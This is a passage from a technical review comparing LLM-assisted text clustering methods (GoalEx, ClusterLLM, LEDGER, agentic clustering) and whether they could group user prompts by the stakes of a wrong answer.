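LDA, an older method, finds groups of words that tend to occur together. By default, GoalEx used GPT-3.5-turbo as the proposer and flan-t5-xl, a smaller model, as the assigner. The stronger version used GPT-4 as the proposer and GPT-3.5-turbo as the assigner.

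INSTRUCTOR received the goal as its instruction, yet it scored 25 for both language and style, slightly below chance. A perfect grouping by topic would get the same score, because each cluster would hold the 256 texts on one topic, with a quarter of them in each language and a quarter in each style. Random clusters score slightly higher because they are a little uneven, which raises the score after matching. Wang and colleagues conclude that INSTRUCTOR has a built-in tendency to cluster by topic. Its training seldom named a property to compare texts by, so it did little to counter that tendency.

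On the news articles, INSTRUCTOR's score for place was far above chance, but the instruction may not be the reason, since E5 scored one point higher without being given a goal. GoalEx scored 76 with descriptions that named countries. Its cluster for Italy scored 94 and its cluster for the United States only 48, perhaps because American newspapers often don't mention that a story takes place in America.

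GoalEx's score of 97 for language is less impressive given that LDA scored 83 without a goal. Texts in different languages share few words, so a method that only counts words can separate them. But LDA can't be given a goal, so it groups these texts by language even when the user wants topics, and it scored close to chance for topic. With only the goal changed, GoalEx scored 98 for topic and 97 for language on the same texts. Like the reversed triplets for intent and emotion, this shows that the method can switch between properties.

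### Descriptions of style that name a subject

GoalEx did barely better than chance on style. The descriptions it selected show part of the reason. All of them began with "has a writing style of", and the table gives the rest in shortened form, with the F1 score for each cluster:

| Correct style | Default models | F1 | Stronger models | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | health and wellness advice | 32 | instructional | 45 |
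| Screenplay | news article | 42 | narrative or storytelling | 51 |
| Rap | instructional text | 22 | rhymes and rhythm | 49 |
| Poem | artistic description | 28 | foreign languages | 34 |

The default proposer followed the form of the request, but "health and wellness advice" is a subject rather than a style, and it matches the texts about sports and health. GPT-4's descriptions for screenplays and rap were roughly right, although rhymes and rhythm are also common in poems. Its other two descriptions missed the intended styles, and one of them described language instead.

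The relevance penalty suggested above might not have caught these mistakes. A hurried rater could give "has a writing style of health and wellness advice" a high score because it repeats words from the goal. To notice the problem, the rater would have to ask whether texts on the same subject could differ in this property.

Changes to the rest of the algorithm made hardly any difference. Style scored 29 without a penalty for overlaps, 28 when the algorithm chose descriptions one at a time to cover as many texts as possible, 28 with a reworded proposer prompt, and 29 with a reworded assigner prompt. Only the stronger models helped, but Wang and colleagues replaced both models at once and did not test the assigner on correct descriptions of style. The wording of the descriptions suggests that the proposals were a large part of the problem, but some of the improvement to 45 may have come from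 the stronger assigner.

### Twelve problems without correct answers

The researchers also assembled 12 collections of texts with realistic goals and no reference clusters. The collections include complaints about products, arguments against spanking, and comments on machine-written summaries, which were to be grouped by the error they point out. The professor reviews that Peng and colleagues used to test InBedder come from the same set. For these 12 collections, the proposer was GPT-4 and the assigner was Claude 1.3. The number of clusters, K, was 8, and a text could belong to several clusters.

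To measure accuracy, the researchers showed crowdworkers a text and two descriptions, one of the text's own cluster and one of another cluster, and asked which fitted the text better. The majority of three workers chose correctly 80% of the time for GoalEx, 71% for INSTRUCTOR and 56% for LDA, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison isn't quite even, because GoalEx described its clusters in short phrases, while the INSTRUCTOR and LDA clusters had lists of five keywords, which may be harder to interpret.

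The researchers themselves judged how relevant each description was to the goal, without knowing which method had produced it. For this comparison, they used another system to describe the INSTRUCTOR and LDA clusters in full phrases. They found GoalEx's description more relevant than INSTRUCTOR's in 30% of comparisons and less relevant in 12%, and saw no clear difference in the other 58%. They found it more relevant than LDA's in 51% of comparisons and less relevant in 13%.

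Some selected descriptions didn't fit the goal. For the arguments against spanking, the goal was to find types of argument, but one of the clusters was "employs rhetorical questions". The loss measures only how well the descriptions divide the texts, and this one may divide them well.

On average, the eight descriptions covered 66% of the texts, and 60% of the texts were in exactly one cluster. Wang and colleagues call the incomplete coverage a key limitation, but argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into a cluster where it doesn't belong. If the assigner fails to match prompts to a description when a danger is implied but not stated, the uncovered prompts could include many of those that most need a careful reply, so a safety team would have to review them separately.

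### From style to stakes

A proposer asked for stakes could return to describing prompts by subject, as it did with style. High stakes might then split into medical, financial and legal harms, which could also happen with InBedder. A person would probably rate such descriptions as relevant, but the clusters could be close to a grouping by subject.

Stakes should be easier than style for the proposer but harder for the assigner. The proposer had to identify the four styles, Twitter, screenplay, rap and poem, from the texts. A sensible description of high stakes, such as "a mistake could injure someone", hardly depends on the collection, and an analyst could even write it by hand and add it to the candidates. The assigner can look for rhymes to recognize rap, but to judge the question about snow chains it has to infer what could happen on the road.

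GoalEx did find some groups based on harm. When the researchers divided complaints about beauty products into finer groups, one group covered allergic reactions, such as hives from a lotion. But customers who complain are describing harm that has already happened, whereas the assigner would have to infer the risk in the parent's question about paracetamol.

In another test, GoalEx again had mixed results when grouping texts by something other than subject matter. Huang and He (2024), in *Text Clustering as Classification with LLMs*, ran it on five other collections and measured accuracy, the share of texts in the right cluster under the best matching of clusters to labels. On comments labelled by emotion, GoalEx reached 11%, while k-means with INSTRUCTOR embeddings reached 25%. On two collections of requests labelled by intent, GoalEx scored 20% to k-means' 57% on one and 51% to k-means'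 33% on the other. These collections have between 18 and 102 groups, often many more than in the original tests, and Wang and colleagues had warned that they hadn't tried the method with more than 50. The low scores may therefore reflect the number of groups as much as the property used to group the texts.

The original results all used models from 2023 or earlier. Even within that period, a stronger pair of models raised the style score from 31 to 45, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of what current models could do. But better models would not change the loss, so a good set of subject descriptions would still score well under it if the proposer generated one.

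No one appears to have published a repeat of the style test with newer models. Zhong and colleagues compared GoalEx with their own method, but only on topics and again with GPT-3.5-turbo and flan-t5-xl. They also used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to group 2,048 real user queries into categories such as "requesting graphic design prompts", but the queries had no labels to score against. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) use Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5-mini to propose and assign categories, but GoalEx isn't among the seven methods they compare their system with.

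Some evidence suggests that proposing categories remains the harder part with a stronger model. With GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues reached 89% to 92% accuracy on three public collections when they supplied the correct categories, but only 68% to 87% when the model had to propose them. Those categories were the usual ones for each collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would keep to a less obvious goal. The style test would be easy to repeat, because Wang and colleagues have published the 1,024 texts, and checking them all against 30 descriptions takes about 31,000 short answers.

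## ClusterLLM and few-shot clustering: language models correct an embedding-based grouping

GoalEx sends a language model about 30 questions for every text in a collection. A cheaper approach keeps the clusters from an ordinary embedding and asks the language model only about doubtful cases. *CLUSTERLLM* (Zhang, Wang and Shang, 2023) improved clusters with 1,024 questions to GPT-3.5, whether a collection had about 3,000 texts or 50,000, at a cost of about 20 US cents per collection.

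However, the embedding also determines which cases look doubtful. If it has grouped the prompts by subject, most doubtful cases will fall between neighbouring subjects, and the language model may seldom compare two high-stakes prompts from different subjects. The corrected clusters could then still be grouped by subject.

### ClusterLLM asks about texts near a border

ClusterLLM starts by clustering the embeddings from INSTRUCTOR or E5, then measures how uncertain each text's cluster is. With z_i for the embedding of text i and μ_k for the centre of cluster k, the text's degree of membership in the cluster is

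$$p_{ik}=\frac{(1+\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k'}(1+\lVert z_i-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The method keeps only the closest 2% of clusters, or the closest two if 2% would be fewer. It rescales their memberships to add up to 1, written p′, and computes the entropy

$$h_i=-\sum_{k} p'_{ik}\log p'_{ik}$$

With two clusters and logarithms to base 2, a text equally far from both centres has the maximum entropy, 1 bit. A text at squared distances of 1 and 9 from the centres has memberships of 5/6 and 1/6 and an entropy of 0.65 bits.

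The fifth of the texts with the highest entropy serve as anchors. For each anchor, ClusterLLM picks two of the closest clusters at random and draws one text from each. The language model then chooses which of the two better matches the anchor under the analyst's goal. Adapted to stakes, with invented prompts, a query might look like this:

| Part of the query | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Select the user prompt that better corresponds with the Query in terms of how much harm a wrong answer could do. |
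| Query (the anchor) | What paracetamol dose can I give my feverish toddler tonight? |
| Choice 1 | What is the usual paracetamol dose for a toddler? It's for a school report. |
| Choice 2 | My toddler has swallowed a button battery. Can it wait until morning? |

The right answer is choice 2. ClusterLLM fine-tunes the embedding model on such answers with the contrastive method used to train INSTRUCTOR. The chosen text is the positive example. The negatives are the rejected text and the texts from other triplets in the batch. K-means then clusters the new embeddings, and the analyst can repeat the procedure from there.

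A model can learn the distinction the analyst wants from this query, but both choices come from clusters near the anchor, so both concern a small child's health. The prompt about the expiring passport would also be a correct second choice, but it would appear only if its cluster were among the closest.

ClusterLLM also makes the language model choose a candidate when both match the anchor or neither does. Zhang and colleagues argue that the answer still gives some information about which text is closer. But if the anchor had high stakes and neither candidate did, the model might well pick the one on the same subject. *SciTopic* (2025), which uses similar triplets to group scientific papers, lets the model answer "Neither" and drops the triplet.

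### Larger gains on intents than on topics

Zhang and colleagues tested ClusterLLM on 14 sets of labels. The table gives mean accuracy for each kind of label, starting from INSTRUCTOR's embeddings and using the correct number of clusters:

| Labels | INSTRUCTOR alone | ClusterLLM | After a second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (4 sets) | 57.8 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| Topic (3) | 41.4 | 43.5 | 43.7 |
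| Type of entity, relation or event (3) | 37.7 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| Domain, such as travel or work (3) | 68.3 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Emotion (1) | 25.2 | 27.5 | 26.8 |

Only part of the improvement comes from the language model's judgement. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned INSTRUCTOR on the same triplets but chose the answers using INSTRUCTOR's original distances. Accuracy still rose to 59.5 on intents (over a third of ClusterLLM's gain) and 42.4 on topics (about half).

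The judgements also helped more for some properties than for others. On triplets of bank messages with exactly one right choice, GPT-3.5 was right 77% of the time and INSTRUCTOR's distances 64%. For emotion, the figures were 65% and 64%, and GPT-4 did worse than both at 62%. Of these properties, only emotion clearly cuts across subjects, as stakes do, and the language models of 2023 added little there. A current model might judge emotion or stakes much better, but it would still choose from the same candidates.

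### Choosing the number of clusters

Triplet questions don't determine how broad the groups should be, so ClusterLLM builds a hierarchy in which every text starts as its own cluster and the two closest clusters merge at each step. It draws one or three pairs of texts from each merge as the number of clusters falls from 200 to 2, for a total of 198 or 594 pairs. The prompt gives the language model four example pairs with explanations, and the model labels whether the two texts in each new pair belong to the same category. ClusterLLM then picks the level of the hierarchy that best matches these labels.

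ClusterLLM can distinguish fine groups from broad ones. On a collection of voice commands with 102 intents in 11 domains, it produced 92 clusters when the examples were about intent and 18 when they were about domain. A standard statistical criterion gave 69 clusters for intent and 64 for domain. But on another collection, which had 10 domains, GPT-3.5's answers led to 107 clusters and GPT-4's to 39. Even correct answers led to at least 31, so the hierarchy caused part of the error.

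Grouping by stakes would have a similar problem. If the hierarchy merges prompts by subject, no level will divide them into high-stakes and low-stakes groups, and correct answers from the language model can't create such a level.

### Keyphrases, constraints and later corrections

*Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering* (Viswanathan, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to use a language model without fine-tuning the embedding model. In each, the analyst writes a short instruction and gives the language model a few examples.

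In keyphrase expansion, GPT-3.5 writes phrases about the property of interest for every text, such as phrases that describe the intent of a bank message. The researchers embed the phrases and attach the result to the text's original embedding. If x is the original embedding and u the embedding of the phrases, the squared distance between two texts is

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\lVert u-u'\rVert^2$$

The phrases can bring the prompts about the feverish toddler and the expiring passport closer together, but the first term still separates them by subject. That fits the earlier result on programming questions, where adding keyphrases about intent barely changed how well the clusters matched intent.

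GPT-3.5 supplies pairwise constraints for use during clustering. It judges 20,000 pairs of texts, and each answer becomes either a must-link (the two texts should share a cluster) or a cannot-link (they should be in different clusters). A variant of k-means adds a penalty w to the inertia for every constraint it violates. Some of the answers are wrong, so it helps that the algorithm can violate a constraint when satisfying it would increase the inertia too much.

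The remaining method corrects finished clusters. It selects the 500 texts whose distances to their nearest and second-nearest clusters differ least. GPT-3.5 compares each text with representative texts from its current cluster. If they don't match, the method tries the four next-closest clusters and moves the text to the first that fits.

The table gives accuracy for the first three collections. For the noun phrases, which the researchers grouped by the person or thing they name, it gives an average of three F1 scores:

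| Method | Bank messages by intent | Assistant requests by intent | Tweets by topic | Noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 65.2 | 80.9 | 59.1 | 76.7 |
| K-means with keyphrases | 65.3 | 79.4 | 62.0 | 80.0 |
| K-means with pairwise constraints | 59.6 | 79.6 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| Correction afterwards | 64.1 | 77.8 | 59.0 | 78.4 |
| Merging the closest clusters | 64.0 | 77.7 | 57.5 | 67.8 |
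| Merging, with keyphrases | 66.4 | 81.3 | 69.8 | 74.7 |

Viswanathan and colleagues found keyphrases the most useful of the three. But keyphrases improved the grouping of intents only slightly, and with k-means they lowered the score for assistant requests. Constraints improved results on tweets and noun phrases but worsened them on both intent collections.

Correcting the clusters afterwards had little effect because GPT-3.5 moved few texts and was often wrong when it did. On the bank messages, it moved 108 of the 500 uncertain texts, and only 42% of these moves were right, although its judgements on pairs were 82% accurate overall. The texts that were hard for the embedding were evidently hard for GPT-3.5 too. Even if all 108 moves had been right, they would have corrected only 3.5% of the collection.

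Keyphrases need one call per text, so their cost grows with the collection, while the other two methods use a fixed number of questions. At 2023 prices, keyphrases for the 3,080 bank messages cost 1.23 US dollars, correction 3.38 and constraints 10.25.

The effect of the instruction is the most encouraging result for steering clusters with a goal. On the noun phrases, keyphrases generated with both an instruction and examples raised the score from 76.7 to 80.0, compared with 79.8 for the instruction alone and 79.1 for the examples alone. These gains are close, but Viswanathan and colleagues also found that without an instruction, the keyphrases sometimes described the wrong property, such as the topic instead of the intent. This is a reason for an analyst who wants to group prompts by stakes to state that goal, even when the examples seem to make it obvious.

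### Constraints with fewer questions

Twenty thousand questions are a lot for a collection of 3,080 texts. In *Cost-Effective Text Clustering with Large Language Models*, Wang and Yang (2025) get more from each question by asking about three texts at a time. A query about three texts is only 50% longer than a query about two, but it yields three constraints instead of one. They select texts from the whole collection, favouring those least similar to the rest. They also give a constraint more weight when its two texts have dissimilar embeddings, so a must-link between the toddler text and the passport text would count for more than one between two questions about fever.

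Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Algorithms for Text Clustering with LLM-Generated Constraints*, query the language model with larger sets of texts instead of pairs. To find must-links, they have the model sort a few texts with similar embeddings into groups. To find cannot-links, they build a set of texts that are far apart, adding a text only if the language model matches it to none of those already in the set.

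Their method needed at least 20 times fewer questions than the pair selection of Viswanathan and colleagues. When a fifth of the bank messages had constraints, it used 480 questions to find must-links instead of 26,580, and 1,637 to find cannot-links instead of 37,715. Its clustering accuracy was comparable to or better than that of earlier constraint methods, and on most collections it peaked when about a fifth of the texts had constraints. Beyond that, the harm from wrong constraints tended to outweigh the benefit of adding more.

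But the saving depends on assumptions that would fail if the goal were to group texts by stakes. The must-link questions include only texts that are already close together. The cannot-link questions do compare distant texts, so the language model's answer could be that the toddler and the passport match. The procedure would then skip the new text and try another without recording a must-link, losing the one answer that connects the two subjects.

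### LEDGER: a network of judgements

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *LEDGER*, use many more judgements and combine them across the collection. For every text, their method looks up the 60 closest texts in the original embedding. A language model receives them in six batches of ten and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to share the first text's category. Two texts can receive two scores, one from each text's own list. If s is the sum of the scores for a pair, n their number and ε a small constant, LEDGER stores

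$$a=\varepsilon+s,\qquad b=\varepsilon+n-s$$

The ratio a/(a + b) measures how strongly the language model's scores support the match, and the sum a + b measures how much evidence there is. So a pair with two scores of 0.8 counts as better established than a pair with a single score of 0.8.

Each pair of texts with a score of at least 0.4 is linked in a network. A neural network then computes a new embedding for each text by mixing in information from texts up to four links away, and learns how much weight to give each distance. It is trained to predict the stored evidence for each pair from the two new embeddings. Two texts that the language model never compared can therefore end up close together if a chain of links connects them.

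On seven sets of labels, LEDGER had the highest mean accuracy with each of four starting embeddings. With E5 it reached 70.9%, against 59.5% for k-means alone and 61.8% for ClusterLLM. ClusterLLM was at a disadvantage because it made at most 256 requests per collection, a quarter of the original number, while LEDGER made about 21,900 on average. The second most accurate method, at 67.9%, was the one Lin, Hasibi and Verberne (2025) introduced in *TWIST*. It has a language model pick each text's matches from its 30 nearest neighbours, averages their representations and repeats the lookup for up to ten rounds.

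Wang and Zhou also trained a small network to imitate the new embeddings, so a large collection doesn't need six requests for every text. The network trained on 22% to 31% as many texts as it then embedded. On voice commands labelled by scenario, accuracy with E5 was 76.4% for the larger collection and 77.9% for the texts that the language model had judged.

Most of LEDGER's improvement did not depend on a stated goal. With the small embedding model MiniLM, k-means alone averaged 58.4%. With an instruction to judge only whether two texts belong to the same class, LEDGER reached 67.1%. Adding a description of the collection and of what counts as a class raised this to 70.7%, but further detail lowered it to 69.1%. So about 70% of the gain came from the language model's default idea of a class, which happened to suit these labels. For grouping prompts by stakes, the default would probably be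 to group by subject, so nearly all the improvement would have to come from the stated goal.

### When two high-stakes prompts never meet

Suppose a collection has 10,000 prompts, with 200 on each of 50 subjects, and half of the prompts on each subject have high stakes. If the embedding groups them perfectly by subject, LEDGER compares the parent's question about paracetamol only with other medical prompts. Even if the language model makes no mistakes, the links form 100 separate networks, a high-stakes and a low-stakes one for each subject, so no chain of links connects the paracetamol question to the passport question.

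Real subjects overlap, so a prompt about a child who falls ill abroad might connect medicine with travel. How much a method depends on such lucky connections varies with where it gets its candidates:

| Method | Texts the language model sees together | Can it connect the toddler and the passport? |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterLLM | Texts from the anchor's closest clusters | Not directly, unless the subjects are neighbours |
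| Keyphrase expansion | None, since it reads each text alone | Yes, but the original embedding still separates them |
| Pairwise constraints | Distant texts at first, then close ones | Yes, through the distant pairs |
| Correction afterwards | A text and its five closest clusters | Rarely |
| Wang and Yang | Texts chosen from the whole collection | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues | Close texts for must-links, distant ones for cannot-links | No, because it skips distant matches |
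| Lin and colleagues | The 30 nearest texts, updated each round | Only through texts in between |
| LEDGER | The 60 nearest texts | Only through texts in between |

Keyphrase expansion, pairwise constraints and Wang and Yang's method therefore avoid the problem of candidates, though none has been shown to group prompts by stakes. The updated lookup in Lin and colleagues' method only partly avoids it, because the lookup favours texts that already share matches, and two high-stakes prompts on unrelated subjects share none at the start.

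Still, comparisons within subjects can sometimes be enough. In the earlier toy embedding of eight prompts, two numbers give the subject and the third is b for high stakes and −b for low stakes. Suppose the language model judges only the four pairs on the same subject and correctly separates the two prompts in each pair. Eight ways of dividing the prompts into two groups fit these judgments. The division by stakes has the lowest inertia, 16a², while the other seven have 16a² + 6b² or 16a² + 8b². It is therefore chosen, even though the language model never compared prompts on different subjects.

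The correct division has the lowest inertia because high stakes shift the embedding in the same direction on every subject. If the direction differed from subject to subject, all eight divisions would have the same inertia and the constraints couldn't identify the correct one. An analyst with some stakes labels can check whether the direction is shared by training a linear probe on prompts about some subjects and testing it on the others.

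A shared direction would also help ClusterLLM and LEDGER, because the networks they train apply what they learn to every text. But ClusterLLM's training would make a shared direction for stakes harder to learn, because it treats the texts from other triplets in the batch as wrong matches for each anchor. Few of those texts would share the anchor's intent when there are 77 intents, but half would share its level of stakes if there were two equally common levels. The training would therefore often push apart texts with the same stakes, such as the toddler and passport prompts.

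A simple remedy is to draw some candidates at random. If 30 of LEDGER's 60 candidates were random, each prompt in the example would have about 15 matches on other subjects, with the same number of questions. This works less well when high stakes are rare. If only one prompt in 100 has high stakes, 30 random candidates contain 0.3 such prompts on average. In that case, the analyst could have a language model describe the possible harm in each prompt and pick candidates with similar descriptions.

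### What the experiments say about inheritance

The ClusterLLM and LEDGER experiments provide only indirect evidence of how often the language model is given two texts that match under the goal but differ in subject.

Zhang and colleagues compared their chosen triplets with triplets drawn at random from the whole collection. Random triplets gave lower accuracy on 12 of the 14 sets of labels, often by a wide margin. For the bank messages, only 23 random triplets had exactly one right choice, compared with 510 of the triplets chosen near a border between groups. When there are many narrow groups, candidates from the first embedding work better than random ones.

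The two exceptions resemble stakes more closely. On emotion, random triplets reached 28.6% and triplets near a border 27.5%, a difference too small to mean much. On assistant requests grouped into ten broad domains, the figures were 60.3% and 52.4%. Correcting GPT-3.5's wrong answers where possible raised the lower figure only to 52.9%, so those errors don't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning packs the texts into small, tight groups, which suits narrow categories but not broad ones. This is compatible with the inheritance argument, since training on close comparisons could produce such groups. But triplets near a border did better on the other two sets of domain labels, so the evidence is mixed.

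LEDGER's results show how much the final clusters depend on the starting embedding. The table averages accuracy over the six sets of labels for requests and gives Reddit, where the labels are communities, separately:

| Starting embedding | Requests, k-means | Requests, LEDGER | Reddit, k-means | Reddit, LEDGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 37.1 | 71.6 | 11.9 | 42.4 |
| MiniLM | 61.0 | 73.5 | 43.2 | 53.4 |
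| INSTRUCTOR | 58.3 | 72.0 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| E5 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

On requests, LEDGER almost eliminates the disadvantage of starting from TF-IDF's word counts, but a gap of about ten points remains on Reddit. This is probably because requests with the same intent tend to share words, so even TF-IDF finds good candidates, while two posts in the same community may have no words in common. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 60 also helped TF-IDF most, by an average of 13.6 points across all seven sets, compared with 5.2 to 7.3 for the other embeddings. A poor first embedding can therefore limit the result even when the same language model makes the judgements.

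These embeddings differ in quality, however, and none of the seven sets of labels clearly cuts across subjects. Two collections have two sets of labels each, but one set is narrow intents and the other is the broader scenarios or domains that contain them. An analyst could test directly whether the first embedding limits the method by running LEDGER twice on the StackOverflow questions labelled by programming language and intent. Both runs would have intent as the goal, but one would use the 60 nearest candidates and the other 60 random ones. The analyst would also count the accepted links that join questions about different programming languages. If random candidates produced more of these links and better agreement with intent, that would be good evidence that the first embedding had limited the method.

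## Agentic clustering and its contemporaries: one set of utterances, two goals

ClusterLLM and LEDGER start from an embedding and follow a fixed order of steps. Löwe and Silcock's method, agentic clustering, starts from written categories, as GoalEx does. It uses several agents, which are language models with different instructions, and a coordinating model chooses which agent to run next based on the state of the work. The analyst supplies the texts, a range for the number of categories and, optionally, a description of the intended grouping, such as "cluster by issue type".

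Every agent receives this description word for word, whereas in GoalEx only the proposer sees the goal. The agent that reviews the finished categories is also told to treat a poor fit with the user's purpose as a serious fault, even if the categories are otherwise sound.

### One run on 2,974 voice commands

Löwe and Silcock tested the method on seven sets of labels. Two of these sets label the same voice commands, the English test set of MASSIVE. One gives each command's domain, such as transport, and the other gives its intent, such as asking about traffic. Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues (2020) collected the commands for *SLURP* by asking crowdworkers questions such as how they would tell a home robot to set an alarm. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) then had translators adapt the English commands into 50 other languages for *MASSIVE*.

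A run that groups the commands by domain goes as follows:

1. Proposers each read a different random sample, typically several hundred commands, and draft categories. Some aim for broad categories and others for narrow ones. This run used six proposers.
2. A synthesizer merges the drafts. Before it combines two categories, it reads some of the commands behind each.
3. An auditor tries to place commands that no agent has seen yet. It rates its confidence in each placement from 1 to 5, or answers that no category fits.
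4. If a category looks weak, an investigator searches the collection for relevant commands and recommends a change, such as a merge or a split, or no change at all.
5. A critic checks the categories for overlaps, gaps, uneven breadth, unclear boundaries and poor descriptions, and checks that their number is within the range.
6. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, assigns each command to a category after reading only the names and descriptions.

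The coordinating model can repeat the middle steps until the critic finds no faults. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.7.

This run ended with 20 categories, compared with 18 labelled domains. It split the domain "play" into music, games, and radio with podcasts, and grouped food orders with searches for nearby places. It also handled some requests well even though they didn't state their subject. All six proposers placed questions such as "do i need a jacket" with the weather forecasts, and the synthesizer turned this into a rule that any question requiring a weather lookup belongs under weather. GPT-5-mini then placed 17 of 18 such questions about clothes and umbrellas correctly. Requests often leave their stakes unstated too, but stakes are usually harder to infer than a link to the weather.

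The agents drew finer distinctions when grouping by intent than when grouping by domain, where they had put traffic, directions and train tickets together under travel. In the intent run, the investigator considered merging the traffic and directions categories because the auditor had placed only two of five likely traffic questions in the traffic category. It kept them separate after finding at least 16 commands about traffic conditions. In the final clusters, 14 of the 15 commands labelled as traffic questions were in the traffic category.

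### The same commands scored against domain and intent

Löwe and Silcock score clusters with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of texts. Let N be the number of all pairs, n_K the number of pairs that share a cluster, n_C the number that share a label, and n_KC the number that share both. Then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{n_{KC}-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_K+n_C)-E},\qquad E=\frac{n_K\,n_C}{N}$$

E is the value of n_KC to expect by chance, so random clusters score about 0 and perfect ones score 1.

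The comparison includes Huang and He's method, TopicGPT and BERTopic. The first two use a language model to write the categories under a fixed prompt, while BERTopic finds dense regions among ordinary embeddings.

| Method | Number of categories supplied | Clusters found (intent, domain) | ARI, intent | ARI, domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic clustering | Exact | 60, 18 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Agentic clustering | Range | 72, 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
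| Agentic clustering without a stated goal | Range | not stated | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ClusterLLM | Exact | 60, 18 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI embeddings with k-means | Exact | 60, 18 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| BERTopic | None | 67, 67 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Huang and He | None | 172, 476 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| TopicGPT | None | 15, 12 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

When every method was given the exact number of clusters, agentic clustering scored 32% higher than the next best method on intents and 45% higher on domains. But producing all seven sets of labels with it cost US$22 for GPT-5-mini plus a $100 subscription for the agents, compared with $1.53 for ClusterLLM.

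Löwe and Silcock call the two sets of labels a natural experiment. Huang and He's method and TopicGPT received the same prompt both times, and the prompt didn't specify whether to match the 60 intents or the 18 domains. The commands were also the same, so the difference between 172 and 476 clusters can't come from the goal and instead shows how much two runs of the same procedure can differ. BERTopic found 67 clusters both times, but its score fell from 0.43 to 0.27 because 67 is close to the number of intents and far from the number of domains.

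### How much the number of categories explains

ARI heavily penalises the wrong number of clusters. Suppose 3,000 commands fall into 20 domains of equal size, each with three intents of 50 commands. A perfect grouping by intent, scored against the domains, has an ARI of 0.48, although no cluster mixes two domains. Splitting each domain into 25 equal parts, for a total of 500 clusters, gives an ARI of 0.06.

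The V-measure gives higher scores here, at 0.85 and 0.65. Löwe and Silcock report an equivalent score, which was 0.61 for domains with Huang and He's 476 clusters. Those clusters therefore probably followed the domains fairly well, and their ARI of 0.12 was low mainly because there were so many of them.

Agentic clustering had a large advantage in this respect. It was given a range extending 20% either side of the correct number of groups, or about 48 to 72 for intents and 14 to 22 for domains. With this range but no stated goal, it scored 0.57 on intents and 0.56 on domains. Adding the goal raised the scores by 0.03 and 0.11. Each figure comes from a single run, and Löwe and Silcock warn against reading much into small differences. The gain on domains may well be real, but the system reached most of its final score on both tasks with the range and no stated goal.

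The audits and reviews made no measurable difference for these two goals. When GPT-5-mini used the synthesizer's first set of categories, the scores stayed at 0.60 and 0.67. The critic may have had little to correct when checking the categories against the goal, because categories of voice commands rarely differ much from domains and intents. The check could matter more for a goal such as stakes, where the proposers are more likely to group by subject instead.

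### A change of fineness or a change of criterion

The labels limit what the comparison can show. Porjazovski, Moisio and Kurimo (2024) explain in *Out-of-distribution generalisation in spoken language understanding* that an intent in SLURP is defined as the combination of a domain, which SLURP calls a "scenario", and an action. Each intent therefore lies within one domain, and an analyst can get from domains to intents just by dividing the groups more finely.

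Changing the criterion produces groups that cut across the old ones. In the table of eight prompts, each of the four subject pairs contains one high-stakes prompt and one low-stakes prompt, so merging pairs cannot separate the two kinds. Splitting every pair does separate them, but it leaves eight single prompts with no indication of which belong together.

SLURP's labels would allow a partial test of a changed criterion. The action "query", for example, occurs with both transport and cooking, so grouping by action would have to bring together commands from different domains. But the test would need to leave out many commands, because most actions occur in only one domain and so already determine it. Porjazovski and colleagues count 46 actions and 59 intents, which means that at most 13 actions can occur in more than one domain.

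Of the other labels that Löwe and Silcock tested, only emotion clearly cuts across subjects. They used 45,446 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Agentic clustering had an ARI of 0.07 without the goal and 0.08 with it, its lowest of seven scores, though no other method did better. Some of the difficulty arises because about 35% of the comments are neutral, and ARI penalises a method for spreading them over the emotions. The goal raised the equivalent of the V-measure from 0.20 to 0.24.

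The goal made the largest difference on CLINC150, a collection of virtual-assistant requests labelled by intent, where it raised the ARI from 0.24 to 0.39. But 18% of these requests fit none of the intents, and the equivalent of the V-measure rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, so much of the gain may have come from deciding which requests to leave out.

### A rare category that the agents merged away

A failure on forum titles suggests that grouping by stakes also risks losing small but valid categories. The synthesizer had correctly created separate categories for the blockchain platforms Ethereum, EOSIO and Tezos. The auditor found only one to four titles at a time for the two smaller platforms, so the investigator merged all three categories because these were too thin to keep.

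The two categories were real but rare. Of the 4,156 titles, 19 belonged to EOSIO and 15 to Tezos, and fewer than half of these 34 name the platform. An auditor could face a similar problem with high-stakes prompts, which may be rare and often don't mention the danger. An analyst who cares about a rare category could say in the goal that it must stay separate, however small it is.

### ClusterFusion: proposing categories is the harder part

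In ClusterFusion, Xu and colleagues use a simpler procedure. They draw a sample of the texts, use embeddings to place similar ones next to each other, and have a language model write a fixed number of topics in one call. The model then assigns each text to a topic separately. The earlier results with GPT-4o suggested that writing the categories is harder than assigning texts to them. Tests with three models on YouTube comments about OpenAI's coding tool Codex support this. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

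| What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample in no particular order | 61.8 | 64.9 | 51.6 |
| Sample sorted by embedding | 66.0 | 69.0 | 56.0 |
| Sample sorted by correct topic | 69.9 | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| The correct topics themselves | 80.0 | 80.5 | 78.1 |

When given the correct topics, the three models score within 2.4 points of each other, so Xu and colleagues describe assignment as nearly saturated. But the models still misplace a fifth of the comments. They differ much more when they have to write the topics themselves. GPT-5 writes them almost perfectly if the sample is already sorted by the correct topic, so the order of the texts seems to be its main obstacle.

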